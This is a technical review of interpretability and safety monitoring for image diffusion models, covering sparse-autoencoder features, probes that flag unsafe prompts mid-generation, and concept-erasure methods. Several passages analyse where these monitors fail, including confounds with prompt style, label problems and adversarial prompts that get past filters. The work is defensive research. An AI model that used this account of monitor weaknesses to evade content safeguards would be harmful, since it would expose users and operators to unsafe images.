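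To test the features, the team ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", from the same starting noise. They then took the features that differed most between the two runs and copied them from one run into the other. A good edit moves the picture toward the new prompt while changing little else. Across 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit, SAE features balanced these two goals better than the blocks' own neurons in every category except deleting an object. They also beat the simpler method of copying the whole activation, though that method was highly effective too. This is good evidence that the generator uses the information in the features, but weaker evidence that the features are the generator's natural parts, since cruder edits to the same activations also work.

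In FLUX.1, a larger model, a few dimensions account for most of the variation in the activations. The first SAEs that Shabalin and colleagues trained on it concentrated on those dimensions, and more than 99% of the features were dead. After the team rescaled the activations so that every dimension varied equally, the share of dead features fell below 30%.

They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, images with each feature's active region painted blue and had it write a description. In a second test, they used Gemini to check whether individual images fitted the description. SAE features generally scored higher than single neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely high. Adding a feature to the activations often produced the expected change, but only when the prompt was related to that feature. For example, adding a feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon"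 but had no effect with "A person".

### From the first denoising step to the last

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of denoising. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active and the object's outline had an IoU above 0.5. They then used these names to predict where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished picture.

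At the first step, predictions from the middle block already reached an IoU of about 0.26, while the model's estimate of the clean image contained nothing recognisable. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the middle of the run. The score of 0.26 is hard to judge without knowing how well a guess from the prompt alone would score, since the main subject of a picture tends to be near the centre.

Such an early signal is compatible with the earlier result that a perfect first estimate depends only on the prompt. If the sampler adds no further noise, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture. The activations are computed from both, so they may contain some information about the coming layout that the averaged estimate has lost. An activation reader could therefore have an advantage over a preview reader at the first step, though a rough location is not enough to judge whether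 the picture will be harmful.

The team also tested when changing a feature changes the picture. In one experiment, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the image, where it would appear 25% of the time by chance. In another, they added features for a cartoon look, beach scenery or paintings across the whole image.

| Time of the change | Object in the chosen quarter | Style closer to the target | Visual difference from the original (LPIPS) |
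|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

The style percentages can mislead because any increase in CLIP's similarity score, however small, counted as a success. The average increase was 0.021 in the middle of the run, but only 0.006 to 0.007 early and late. Early changes rearranged the scene without giving it the target style, and late changes altered only fine texture. Location can therefore be changed at the start of the run, and style in the middle.

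Separate dictionaries make it difficult to follow one concept through a run, because feature 1,722 at one step has no fixed relation to feature 1,722 at another. Surkov and colleagues found that their one-step dictionary still reconstructed activations well in longer runs, even in the base SDXL model. Yeung and colleagues instead built time into the training data. Neighbouring steps resemble each other so closely that a linear formula predicts about two-thirds of the variation in later activations. The researchers subtracted this prediction and kept the remainder,

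rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where aᵢ is the activation at step i. They then trained one SAE on the first activation and all the remainders together. For 64% of its features, at least three-fifths of the effect fell on a single transition between steps, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw sequence.

Yeung and colleagues tested the new features by switching the prompt partway through a run, for instance from a cat to a tiger, and training a linear classifier to detect when the switch happened. The classifier was right 45% of the time with the new features and 31% with those of the raw-sequence SAE, while chance was 25%. Once the researchers removed differences in the size of the change, the new features reached 54% but the original activations reached 60%, so the SAE had lost some of the information. In a similar test on a transformer generator, the features did better than the activations,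 at 80% against 68%. The researchers leave open what the features mean and whether they cause the changes.

Another response to unclear features is to fix their meanings in advance. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) listed attributes such as blond hair, a gun or a boat, and reserved ten numbers for each. An attribute's numbers could be nonzero only when the prompt contained it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, then swapped brown hair for blond in combinations absent from the training set. The hair colour was right in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed.

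This removes the problem of naming features, but the method no longer searches for unexpected concepts. The researchers also applied it only to the text embedding, which does not depend on the starting noise.

### How far to trust a feature

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that ordinary SAEs are highly sensitive to the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on a language model with the same data but different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Bohacek and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring every direction in the SAE's dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. An operator could also keep a monitor consistent by never retraining its dictionary, but the features would still depend on the seed used to train it.

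Features that look meaningful can also come from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on automatic interpretation as those from trained models. Results from linear probes on an untrained DINOv3 are a similar reason for caution. Some structure in the input, such as patches of similar colour, survives random processing. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their naming method may pick up simple characteristics like colour. A convincing study would compare a trained generator with an untrained copy.

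Two further defects arise because training favors using few features. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrow ones, so "blood" might become blood on skin, blood on snow and blood on a knife. In *feature absorption*, the general feature remains but does not activate wherever a narrower one applies. Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in language models, where a feature for words beginning with a certain letter failed to activate on some words that had their own features. A monitor that used only the general "blood" feature could miss blood on a knife for the same reason. Using several features together helps, and Baker searches for the smallest set, up to 64, that keeps 95% of the accuracy of a classifier using the whole dictionary.

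Naming the features is another source of error. Tinaz and colleagues point out that language models asked to summarise what a set of images has in common can miscount, misjudge spatial relations or mention objects that aren't there. Their own method avoids this but can only assign names in its object detectors' vocabulary. They also found features that were active only in certain corners or along the edges, whatever the picture contained. They suspect that these features activate because the SAE has to activate k features even when fewer than k are meaningful.

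Two methods can get similar scores for the names given to their features and still find different kinds of concepts. Shabalin and colleagues compared SAEs with a method that builds its dictionary directly from stored activations. The two scored about the same, but the SAE features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces, while the other method's features more often stood for colours, textures and regions.

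Finally, the concept may not be in the dictionary. The SAEs that Tinaz and colleagues trained on prompted activations explained 45% to 65% of the variation with 20 active features. The reconstruction leaves out the rest, which could include a rare symbol or a particular character.

Baker tested how well small sets of SDXL Turbo features control 20 ordinary objects. A score of 0.5 means no effect, and 1 means removing the object without harming others. At the best strength found, the method scored 1.00 for bears but 0.51 for humans. A different way of choosing features raised the score for humans to 0.87, so failing to find features that control a concept does not prove that the concept is absent.

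### Features compared with plain probes

None of these studies of image generators compared how well an SAE feature and a plain linear probe on the same activations detect harmful pictures. Baker trains both kinds of classifier, but uses them to choose features and set the strength of edits. The closest evidence comes from text, where Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a language model. Plain probes did better than probes on SAE features, particularly on prompts unlike the training examples.

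The encoder computes its features from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. This is also a general reason to expect no large gain from using them. The features could still help if they made a concept easier to learn from a few examples or separated it from misleading background cues.

SAEs have a clearer advantage when there are no labels. Bohacek and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,000 DINOv2 features to compare 10,000 real pictures with those that four generators made from the same captions. The generators produced some concepts too rarely, including bird feeders and DVD discs, which few people would have thought to test. A safety team could use the same approach to find an overlooked kind of harmful content, then label examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

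## Probes that read diffusion models during generation

Researchers can train a probe on labelled examples at any layer and any denoising step of an image generator to find out how early a property becomes detectable. In recent studies, small probes detected most unsafe requests less than a third of the way through generation. It is less clear whether these probes rely on the partly formed image or mainly on the prompt.

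### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), an early study of this kind, looked at the layout of scenes. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 15 denoising steps. One vision model outlined the main object in each finished picture, and another estimated the depth at each pixel. The researchers discarded corrupted pictures, pictures without depth, and any with explicit sexual or violent content, then used 246 of the remaining 617 for training and 371 for testing.

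They fitted a separate linear probe at each step for each of the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers, where positions in the latent exchange information. For the main object, they report the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. For depth, they report the average error.

| Source of the activations | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
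|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Network that converts latents to pixels | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first five steps. Probes on the random network did much worse, so most of what the probes read came from training.

By the second step, the probes could outline the main object, while the model that had supplied the reference outlines detected nothing in the decoded picture. The depth model failed on decoded pictures until step 11. However, the comparison puts the decoded pictures at a disadvantage, because the team decoded the noisy latent rather than the one-step clean estimate, which would have been easier to recognise.

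Chen and colleagues also tested whether the generator uses this information. They shifted an object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's reading matched the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. Across 1,855 attempts, the object in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. For scene layout, there is therefore evidence that a linear probe can read the information and that the generator uses it. The study did not cover harmful content, which the team had removed.

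### Answering questions about an unfinished picture

Other probes predict a property of the whole picture. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes small networks that read the denoiser's activations about 20% of the way through a run and predict how good the result will be. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) makes a similar prediction from early cross-attention maps in SDXL and FLUX.

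In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a much more general reader, a language model with eight billion parameters that takes activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and answers questions about the finished picture. A smaller network first compresses the activations into 64 vectors, which the language model processes along with the question. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 runs. The questions covered details in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing, and details the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter A.

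The team tested the reader on 1,000 new runs at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. At each of these steps it did better than a vision-language model that answered the same questions from the decoded clean estimate, and the gap was particularly large at step 6. Accuracy was low when the researchers withheld the activations or swapped them between questions, so the reader was using the activations and not only the wording of the question.

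Answers about details stated in the prompt were roughly as accurate early in generation as late, while answers about unstated details improved during the run. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy changed least for object placement, lighting and viewpoint. Textures, clothing, hair and colours became much easier to read later. If nudity follows the same pattern as clothing, a monitor that runs early could miss nudity that the prompt doesn't mention.

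The comparison with the vision-language model doesn't show whether activations contain more information than the preview. The activation reader was trained on millions of questions about this generator, while the vision-language model was general-purpose. The comparison also lacked a control reader that received the prompt but no activations. Such a control matters because some "unstated" details are easy to guess from the prompt, such as the color of a wedding dress, which is usually white.

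### Monitors on the text encoder

The internal monitors that need the least compute read the text encoder, before denoising starts. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, adds a small trained layer to CLIP's text encoder that compares a prompt with each entry on a list of forbidden concepts. The system blocks the prompt if the prompt's vector is close enough to any listed concept's vector. An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining.

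A language model created the training data by writing unsafe prompts for each concept, then rewriting them to remove the harm and keep the rest. For the concept "murder", one pair is "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Training moved the unsafe prompt's vector toward the concept and the safe prompt's vector away from it.

Training on the safe prompts mattered most for detecting synonyms of the listed concepts. When Liu and colleagues left the safe prompts out, AUROC on prompts with synonyms fell from the full system's 0.914 to 0.607. On prompts that named the concept outright, it fell only from 0.985 to 0.922, so testing only explicit prompts would have hidden most of the drop.

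Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics*, use a simpler reader. (NSFW means "not safe for work".) Their system, HiddenGuard, known as AEIOU in an earlier version, finds one direction for each of the encoder's attention heads:

u = S⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe).

Here μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the head's average outputs for unsafe and safe prompts, and S measures how much the outputs vary within each group. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that are small compared with this variation. A prompt's score is the average, over all heads, of how far each head's output extends along that head's direction.

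HiddenGuard detected 96.6% of unsafe prompts, with a false-positive rate of 0.85%, on a collection of about 35,000 prompts, 5,000 of which were used for training. It took 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. With only ten training prompts, its accuracy was still 93.8%.

These results may depend heavily on the choice of prompts. All the safe prompts were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with plain descriptions, and Wang and colleagues had removed any caption containing a sensitive word. Many of the unsafe prompts came from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by users of image generators. One that the paper lists under "hate" asks for a ghost emoji as a flat, glossy sticker with a white outline. The prompt contains nothing hateful, but it doesn't read like a photo caption.

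The results by layer also suggest that vocabulary accounts for most of the difference between the two groups. Using only the first of CLIP's 12 layers, HiddenGuard had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.998 for the best layers, even though the heads in the first layer output little more than weighted sums of the vectors for individual words.

### In-Generation Detection

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2025) introduced In-Generation Detection (IGD), which checks for unsafe content during denoising. IGD takes the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50, flattens it into one list of numbers, and passes it to a five-layer neural network. If the network classifies the run as unsafe, generation stops.

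The researchers trained the network on 1,400 I2P prompts (200 from each of seven categories of harm) and 1,400 COCO captions. Its accuracy was 91.0% on new prompts from the same two sources and 93.9% on a mix of COCO captions and prompts that attack methods had altered to get past filters. The paper's headline figure, 92.45%, is the average of the two. Seven text filters averaged between 53% and 65%.

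IGD is less usable as a monitor than its accuracy suggests. Catching 95% of the unaltered I2P prompts would also mean blocking 26% of the harmless prompts.

Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers at later steps. On I2P and COCO, accuracy fell from 91.0% at step 5 to 84.5% at step 10 and 80.8% at step 15, then recovered gradually to 90.3% at step 50. A classifier that relies on the forming picture should become more accurate as the picture becomes clearer. The dip may occur because classifiers rely on traces of the prompt at early steps and on the picture at later ones. Yang and colleagues don't test this, and differences between training runs may have contributed.

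The tests of network size show that a simpler reader may be enough:

| Layers in the classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | False positives when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.2% | 0.965 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 26.1% |
| 10 | 89.8% | 0.928 | 45.9% |

The three-layer network ranked the prompts best of the three, but its threshold was badly placed, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The paper chose five layers based on accuracy and did not report a linear probe.

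### Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, replaced the neural network with logistic regression, a kind of linear probe. Their method, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), uses the two predictions that classifier-free guidance makes at each step. It works as follows:

1. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, record the activations of one middle layer for both predictions and subtract them: D = H(prompt) − H(no prompt).
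2. For each channel, meaning one entry of the activation vector, compute the mean of D over all positions in the picture and its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared value.
3. Join the results from the three steps into one list. A layer with 1,280 channels gives 3 × 2 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers.
4. Put these numbers on a common scale, then reduce them to 128 by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations that vary most across the training examples.
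5. Apply the logistic regression to obtain a risk score.

If a channel of D has the values 2, −2, 2 and −2 at four positions, its mean is 0, the same as if the prompt had no effect, but its RMS is 2. The mean shows whether the prompt pushes a channel up or down overall, while the RMS shows how strongly the prompt affects it in either direction. Neither shows where in the picture the effect occurs.

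Each detector covers one generator and one kind of harm, either nudity or violence. The researchers fitted it on 144 plain examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples, with no attack prompts. They then used 200 other harmless prompts to set the threshold. For a new score s, the rule computes

p = (1 + number of harmless scores at or above s) / 201

and stops the run if p is at most 0.075. In other words, it stops a run if no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored as high. If future harmless prompts resemble these 200, the rule should stop at most 7.5% of them on average.

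For the main comparison, Li and colleagues instead set each method's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 300 harmless test prompts. For three of the methods, the table gives the share of unsafe prompts detected. Each figure is an average over six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, with equal weight for the two kinds of harm.

| Generator | CSTI | IGD | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
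| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 40.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 40.3% |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 42.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 75.9% | 42.8% |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 41.2% |

CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and collection. It was compared with two text filters and two monitors that work during generation, one of them Wukong. CSTI detected 95% to 100% of the I2P prompts for nudity but only 83% to 92% of those for violence. The 5% false alarm rate is approximate because it is based on 15 false alarms out of 300. The true rate at such a threshold could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

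Detection depended strongly on the choice of layer. In SDXL, detection of nudity rose from 73.6% at the earliest layer examined to 97.6% in the middle of the network. In Z-Image, a transformer, detection of violence rose from 42.4% at the first layer to 95.5% at layer 14. A plausible reason is that the prompt has had little influence on the image activations in the first layers.

The choice of step mattered less. Using activations from step 5 alone, the probes detected 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts. Across both categories, they detected 92.2% using step 15 alone and 94.5% using all three steps together.

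Li and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a random forest and a small neural network on the same 128 numbers. Logistic regression had the best overall average, with 96.5% for nudity and 92.5% for violence. This supports using a simple monitor that needs little compute, but it's weak evidence that the generator represents nudity as a single direction. With only 400 training examples, a more flexible classifier has little chance to learn a more complex boundary. The RMS is also a nonlinear function of the activations. With the means alone, which are linear, detection fell from 94.5% to 85.9%.

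Stopping after step 15 shortened a blocked run by 61% to 72%. Runs that pass the check still take the full time, so if one request in 100 is unsafe, the operator saves less than 1% of its total computing time.

### Harm or writing style?

IGD's training data contain only two of four possible kinds of prompt:

| | Written like a photo caption | Written like a prompt for an image generator |
|---|---|---|
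| Safe | COCO | None |
| Unsafe | None | I2P |

A probe that detects harm would give the same answers on these data as one that detects writing style. Users of image generators often add terms such as "highly detailed" or "digital painting", which people rarely use to describe a photograph. Such terms change the activations, and would do so at every layer and step. Testing on new prompts from the same two sources doesn't show which of the two a probe detects, because the new prompts differ in the same way.

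Latent Guard was trained on matched safe and unsafe prompts that came from neither I2P nor COCO, and its AUROC on the two together was only 0.749. HiddenGuard, which trained on samples from both, scored 0.998 on its wider mix of prompts. The two systems differ in other ways, so training on the same sources used for testing may explain only part of the gap.

One of IGD's additional tests partly covers unsafe prompts written like photo captions. It used 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, selected for toxic language and for sentence structure similar to COCO captions. IGD was 89.7% accurate, so it must have learned more than sentence structure. But Detoxify, an ordinary text classifier that had been no better than chance on I2P, reached 99.7%. When the harm is plain from the words, a text filter can do better without running the generator. None of IGD's tests included harmless prompts in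 the style of I2P, which would show whether style alone triggers IGD.

CSTI is less exposed to this problem because the researchers fitted it on plain examples of each concept instead of the collections they tested it on, but its scores still seem to depend on the source of the harmless prompts. The threshold rule should stop no more than 7.5% of harmless prompts, but detectors that used only step 5, 10 or 15 stopped 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4% of those in the test set. Such a large excess suggests that the test prompts differed from the 200 used to set the threshold. The version that combines all three steps stopped 4.2%, which is within the limit.

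A separate problem is that the "unsafe" label in I2P describes the request, not the picture. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 647 I2P prompts and 647 COCO captions, and two image classifiers judged 41% of the pictures inappropriate. The share of I2P pictures judged inappropriate was therefore at most 82% if that figure covers the whole set, or 41% if it covers only the I2P half. IGD blocked about 90% of I2P prompts in a test set of the same design, so it probably stopped some runs whose pictures those classifiers would have passed, and the I2P labels count those blocks as successes.

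Li and colleagues chose this kind of label deliberately, to stop risky requests whether or not the attack succeeds, partly because even a failed attack may spoil the picture. This is a reasonable policy for a service, but it makes a prompt filter the natural method to compare against. The subtraction in CSTI also favours information about the prompt, since both sets of activations come from the same starting latent and differ only in whether the network receives the prompt. The obvious baseline would be logistic regression on the text encoder's output, fitted on the same 400 examples, but the comparison doesn't include one. It also doesn't include a classifier of the finished image, so it can't show whether reading activations is more accurate than looking at the picture.

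Labels can come from the generated picture instead of the request. Han and Lee trained a small network to predict, from the clean estimate, the scores that the two image classifiers gave to the same estimate after decoding. It reached an AUROC of 0.96. This method avoids confusing what was requested with what the picture shows, but the AUROC measures how closely the network reproduces the classifiers' judgments, including their mistakes.

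### Control tasks

Researchers who probe language models have a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a second test with meaningless labels. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

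selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have reached its part-of-speech score largely by memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

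Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is absent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it means we cannot tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure or on spurious features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also objects that, even with random labels, the control score may not depend on the probe alone. To look up a word's random label, the probe must first identify the word, which is easier from some activations than from others.

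For image monitors, a probe that recognises where a prompt came from is a bigger worry than one that memorises individual words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, controls for this kind of problem by assigning one random label to all examples from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position, which shows whether the probe can separate successes from failures when position no longer helps.

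The same approach would work for IGD or HiddenGuard. Researchers could first train the same kind of probe to distinguish COCO captions from harmless prompts written by users of image generators. High accuracy would confirm that a probe can easily identify a prompt's source. They could then measure how well the original probe separates safe from unsafe prompts within a single source. If it does much worse there than on the mixed data, the published figures overstate its ability to detect harm.

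Researchers can test whether a probe reads the developing picture or only the prompt by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the seed. Suppose a borderline prompt gives 30 unsafe pictures and 70 safe ones from 100 seeds. A prompt filter assigns all 100 runs the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. If a probe at step 15 ranks the 30 unsafe runs above most of the safe ones, it must be using information that the prompt doesn't contain.

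## Changing internal concepts to see whether the image changes

Even a probe that ranks seeds correctly under a fixed prompt may rely on information that the generator doesn't use. Changing the activations can show whether the generator uses it. For example, a run might produce a surgeon in a bloodstained gown. If subtracting a direction for blood removes the stains but leaves the surgeon, the gown and the lighting unchanged, the generator uses that direction, or something closely tied to it, to draw blood.

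The rest of the picture needs to stay the same, because a large enough change in any direction ruins the picture and makes any blood in it unrecognisable. A careful experiment therefore measures the damage to everything else and compares the chosen direction with random ones of the same length. Varying the strength of the change also helps. If the concept fades gradually while its surroundings stay the same, accidental damage is a poor explanation.

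A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The generator may not use the direction, or it may also get the concept from a second source that the change didn't affect.

### The semantic latent space

The *bottleneck* of a U-Net is its middle layer, where the grid of activations is smallest. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed editing pictures by changing the activations there, which they called *h-space*. They tested the idea on several diffusion models that took no text prompt and were trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or portraits in art.

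Each denoising step first forms the clean estimate and then adds back some of the predicted noise to reach the next latent. Kwon and colleagues add a shift, Δh, to the bottleneck activations h for the first part only. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the deterministic form of the step, which is

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P(ε with h + Δh) + D(ε with h),

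where ε is the predicted noise, P the clean estimate computed from it, D the part that points back toward the noise, and ᾱₜ₋₁ a constant set by the noise schedule. The edit applies only during the early steps.

Kwon and colleagues reported four properties of h-space. The same shift has the same effect on different images (homogeneity). Doubling a shift strengthens its effect, and adding two shifts combines their effects (linearity). Shifts do not degrade the image (robustness), and the same shift works at different steps (consistency across timesteps).

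Homogeneity is the most informative of these because the researchers found their shifts by optimisation, using CLIP to score the edited pictures. With enough freedom, an optimiser can find a change that makes one face smile, whether or not the model has a general direction for smiling. If the same shift works on other faces, a general direction is a much better explanation.

Treating the two parts of the step differently turned out to be unnecessary. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), applying a larger shift to both parts gave much the same edits.

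The bottleneck is still in use. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses it to guide artistic style and reports that its activations for different artists' pictures form separate clusters at four noise levels. The clusters alone show only that style can be decoded from those activations.

The early results have a narrow scope. Each of the 2022 models produced one kind of picture, so a direction for smiling only had to work on faces. Transformer-based generators also have no bottleneck to edit.

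### Removing concepts with sparse autoencoders

*Concept erasure* means changing a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Most methods retrain some of the generator's weights, but three from 2025 leave the weights unchanged and edit the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) while the generator runs. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) makes these edits in the denoiser. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) make them in the text encoder.

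| Study | Generator | Where | Removal | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned | Two cross-attention blocks in the U-Net | 96.8% for styles, 84.2% for objects | 98.7% of other styles and 90.1% of other objects still recognisable |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text encoder, layer 10 of 12 | Pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36% | FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67 |
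| Tian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text encoder | Detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18 | FID went from 14.73 to 14.64 |

FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of a reference set, so a lower score is better. It can miss damage that affects only a few images.

Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE for objects and one for styles on activations from all 50 denoising steps. The generator came from a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. To find the features for a concept, they compared each feature's share of the total activation on pictures with and without it. A feature that accounts for 30% of the activation on pictures of dogs and 1% on other pictures scores 0.29 for "dog". On average, the method selected only 1.9 features per object.

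A simple classifier could also identify the object from these few features at most denoising steps, so the study tests both whether the features reveal the object and whether the generator uses them. To remove the concept, the program finds each selected feature whose value is above its average on pictures of the concept, then multiplies that value by the average and by a negative number. For example, with a value of 3, an average of 2 and a multiplier of −1, the new value is −1 × 2 × 3 = −6. This edit changes the value by 9, whereas setting the feature to zero would change it by only 3. The generator clearly responds to these features, but part of the effect may come from pushing the activations in the opposite direction, further than is needed to remove the concept.

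Removing objects did more damage than removing styles. When the target was an object, a classifier recognised the requested style in only 76.8% of pictures. SalUn, a method that retrains selected weights, removed slightly more objects (86.9%) and kept 99.6% of styles, so the classifier's limitations do not explain the loss. A high removal rate alone is weak evidence of a precise edit, since another method, ESD, removed 92.2% of objects but kept only 55.8% of other objects.

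The prompts used to train the SAEs named the same objects and styles as the benchmark. Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy for concepts missing from training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that unsupervised training may spread one concept over several features, and uses labels to tie concepts more closely to features.

Kim and Ghadiyaram add a steering vector to the text encoder's activations x:

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C)).

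Here x_C is the encoder's output for a phrase describing the concept, ENC turns it into SAE features, W_dec turns those features back into activations, and λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the picture away from the concept. On I2P prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell steadily, from 2.59% at λ = −0.1 to 0.36% at −0.5. Twenty-two volunteers who compared 50 harmless pictures with their steered versions showed no overall preference.

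However, much of this effect does not require an SAE. A *negative prompt*, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with words for the unwanted content, reduced nudity to 0.74%. The SAE had a clearer advantage on four collections of adversarial prompts, which are written to get around safeguards. Nudity on these averaged 4.3% with the SAE, 27.0% with the negative prompt and 87.1% with no defence. The main comparison does not include a control that subtracts the phrase's own embedding, which would show how much the SAE contributes.

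Tian and colleagues select the features most active for a target, discard any that are also active for a list of concepts they want to keep, and scale down the rest. Even an unedited SAE reconstruction loses some information, so they leave the original embedding unchanged if the prompt contains no target. To decide whether it contains one, they apply a threshold to the squared difference between each original embedding and the SAE's version, which is why they describe the SAE as a classifier.

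In one test, they erased 50 celebrities at once. A face recogniser identified none of them in the new pictures, while its accuracy on 100 other celebrities stayed at 89.1%. Much of this precision comes from the threshold, because a prompt that the program doesn't edit gives the same picture as before. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how specific the features are. All of these celebrities' names were in the SAE's training data, but on 10,000 user prompts outside that data, the pictures stayed close to the originals, with an FID of 0.91 between the two sets.

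The nudity total obscures differences between body parts. Detections of female breasts fell from 266 to none, but detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 10. The male genitalia counts are small, but they show how an edit based on four words ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") can miss part of what a policy forbids.

Editing the text encoder shows that the denoiser depends on the text embedding, which was already known, but it doesn't show whether the denoiser has its own feature for nudity. Of the three studies, only Cywiński and Deja's tests features inside the denoiser, and its benchmark covers styles and ordinary objects.

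### Projecting a prompt away from a concept

A simpler method removes concepts using only a list of vectors. *InGuard* tests this on five current generators with a component called SAGE, which edits the text embeddings of prompts that a classifier has flagged as risky. SAGE has 34 concept vectors: 13 for pornography, 11 for gore, and an English and a Chinese name for each of five protected characters. It applies only the vectors that match the predicted risks, so a prompt gets at most 26.

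The selected vectors form the columns of a matrix C. The matrix

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects an embedding onto the space that these vectors span, and I − P keeps the remainder, where I is the identity matrix. The middle factor corrects for the vectors' lengths and for any overlap between them.

Suppose the only concept vector is c = (0.6, 0.8), and a word has the embedding p = (2, 1). Since c has length 1, the middle factor is 1. The dot product p·c is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of p along c is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from p leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with c is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A linear probe along c can no longer detect the concept in this word.

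SAGE adds two steps. Before removing the concept, it projects the word onto the space spanned by versions of the prompt that each have one word masked, in order to preserve the word's role in the sentence. It then blends the original and projected embeddings:

new embedding = (1 − γ) · original + γ · projected.

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a score for how strongly the word seems to contribute to the risk. If we ignore the masking step, setting γ = 0.5 in the example gives the vector (1.4, 0.2). The dot product of this vector with c is 1, so half of the concept remains.

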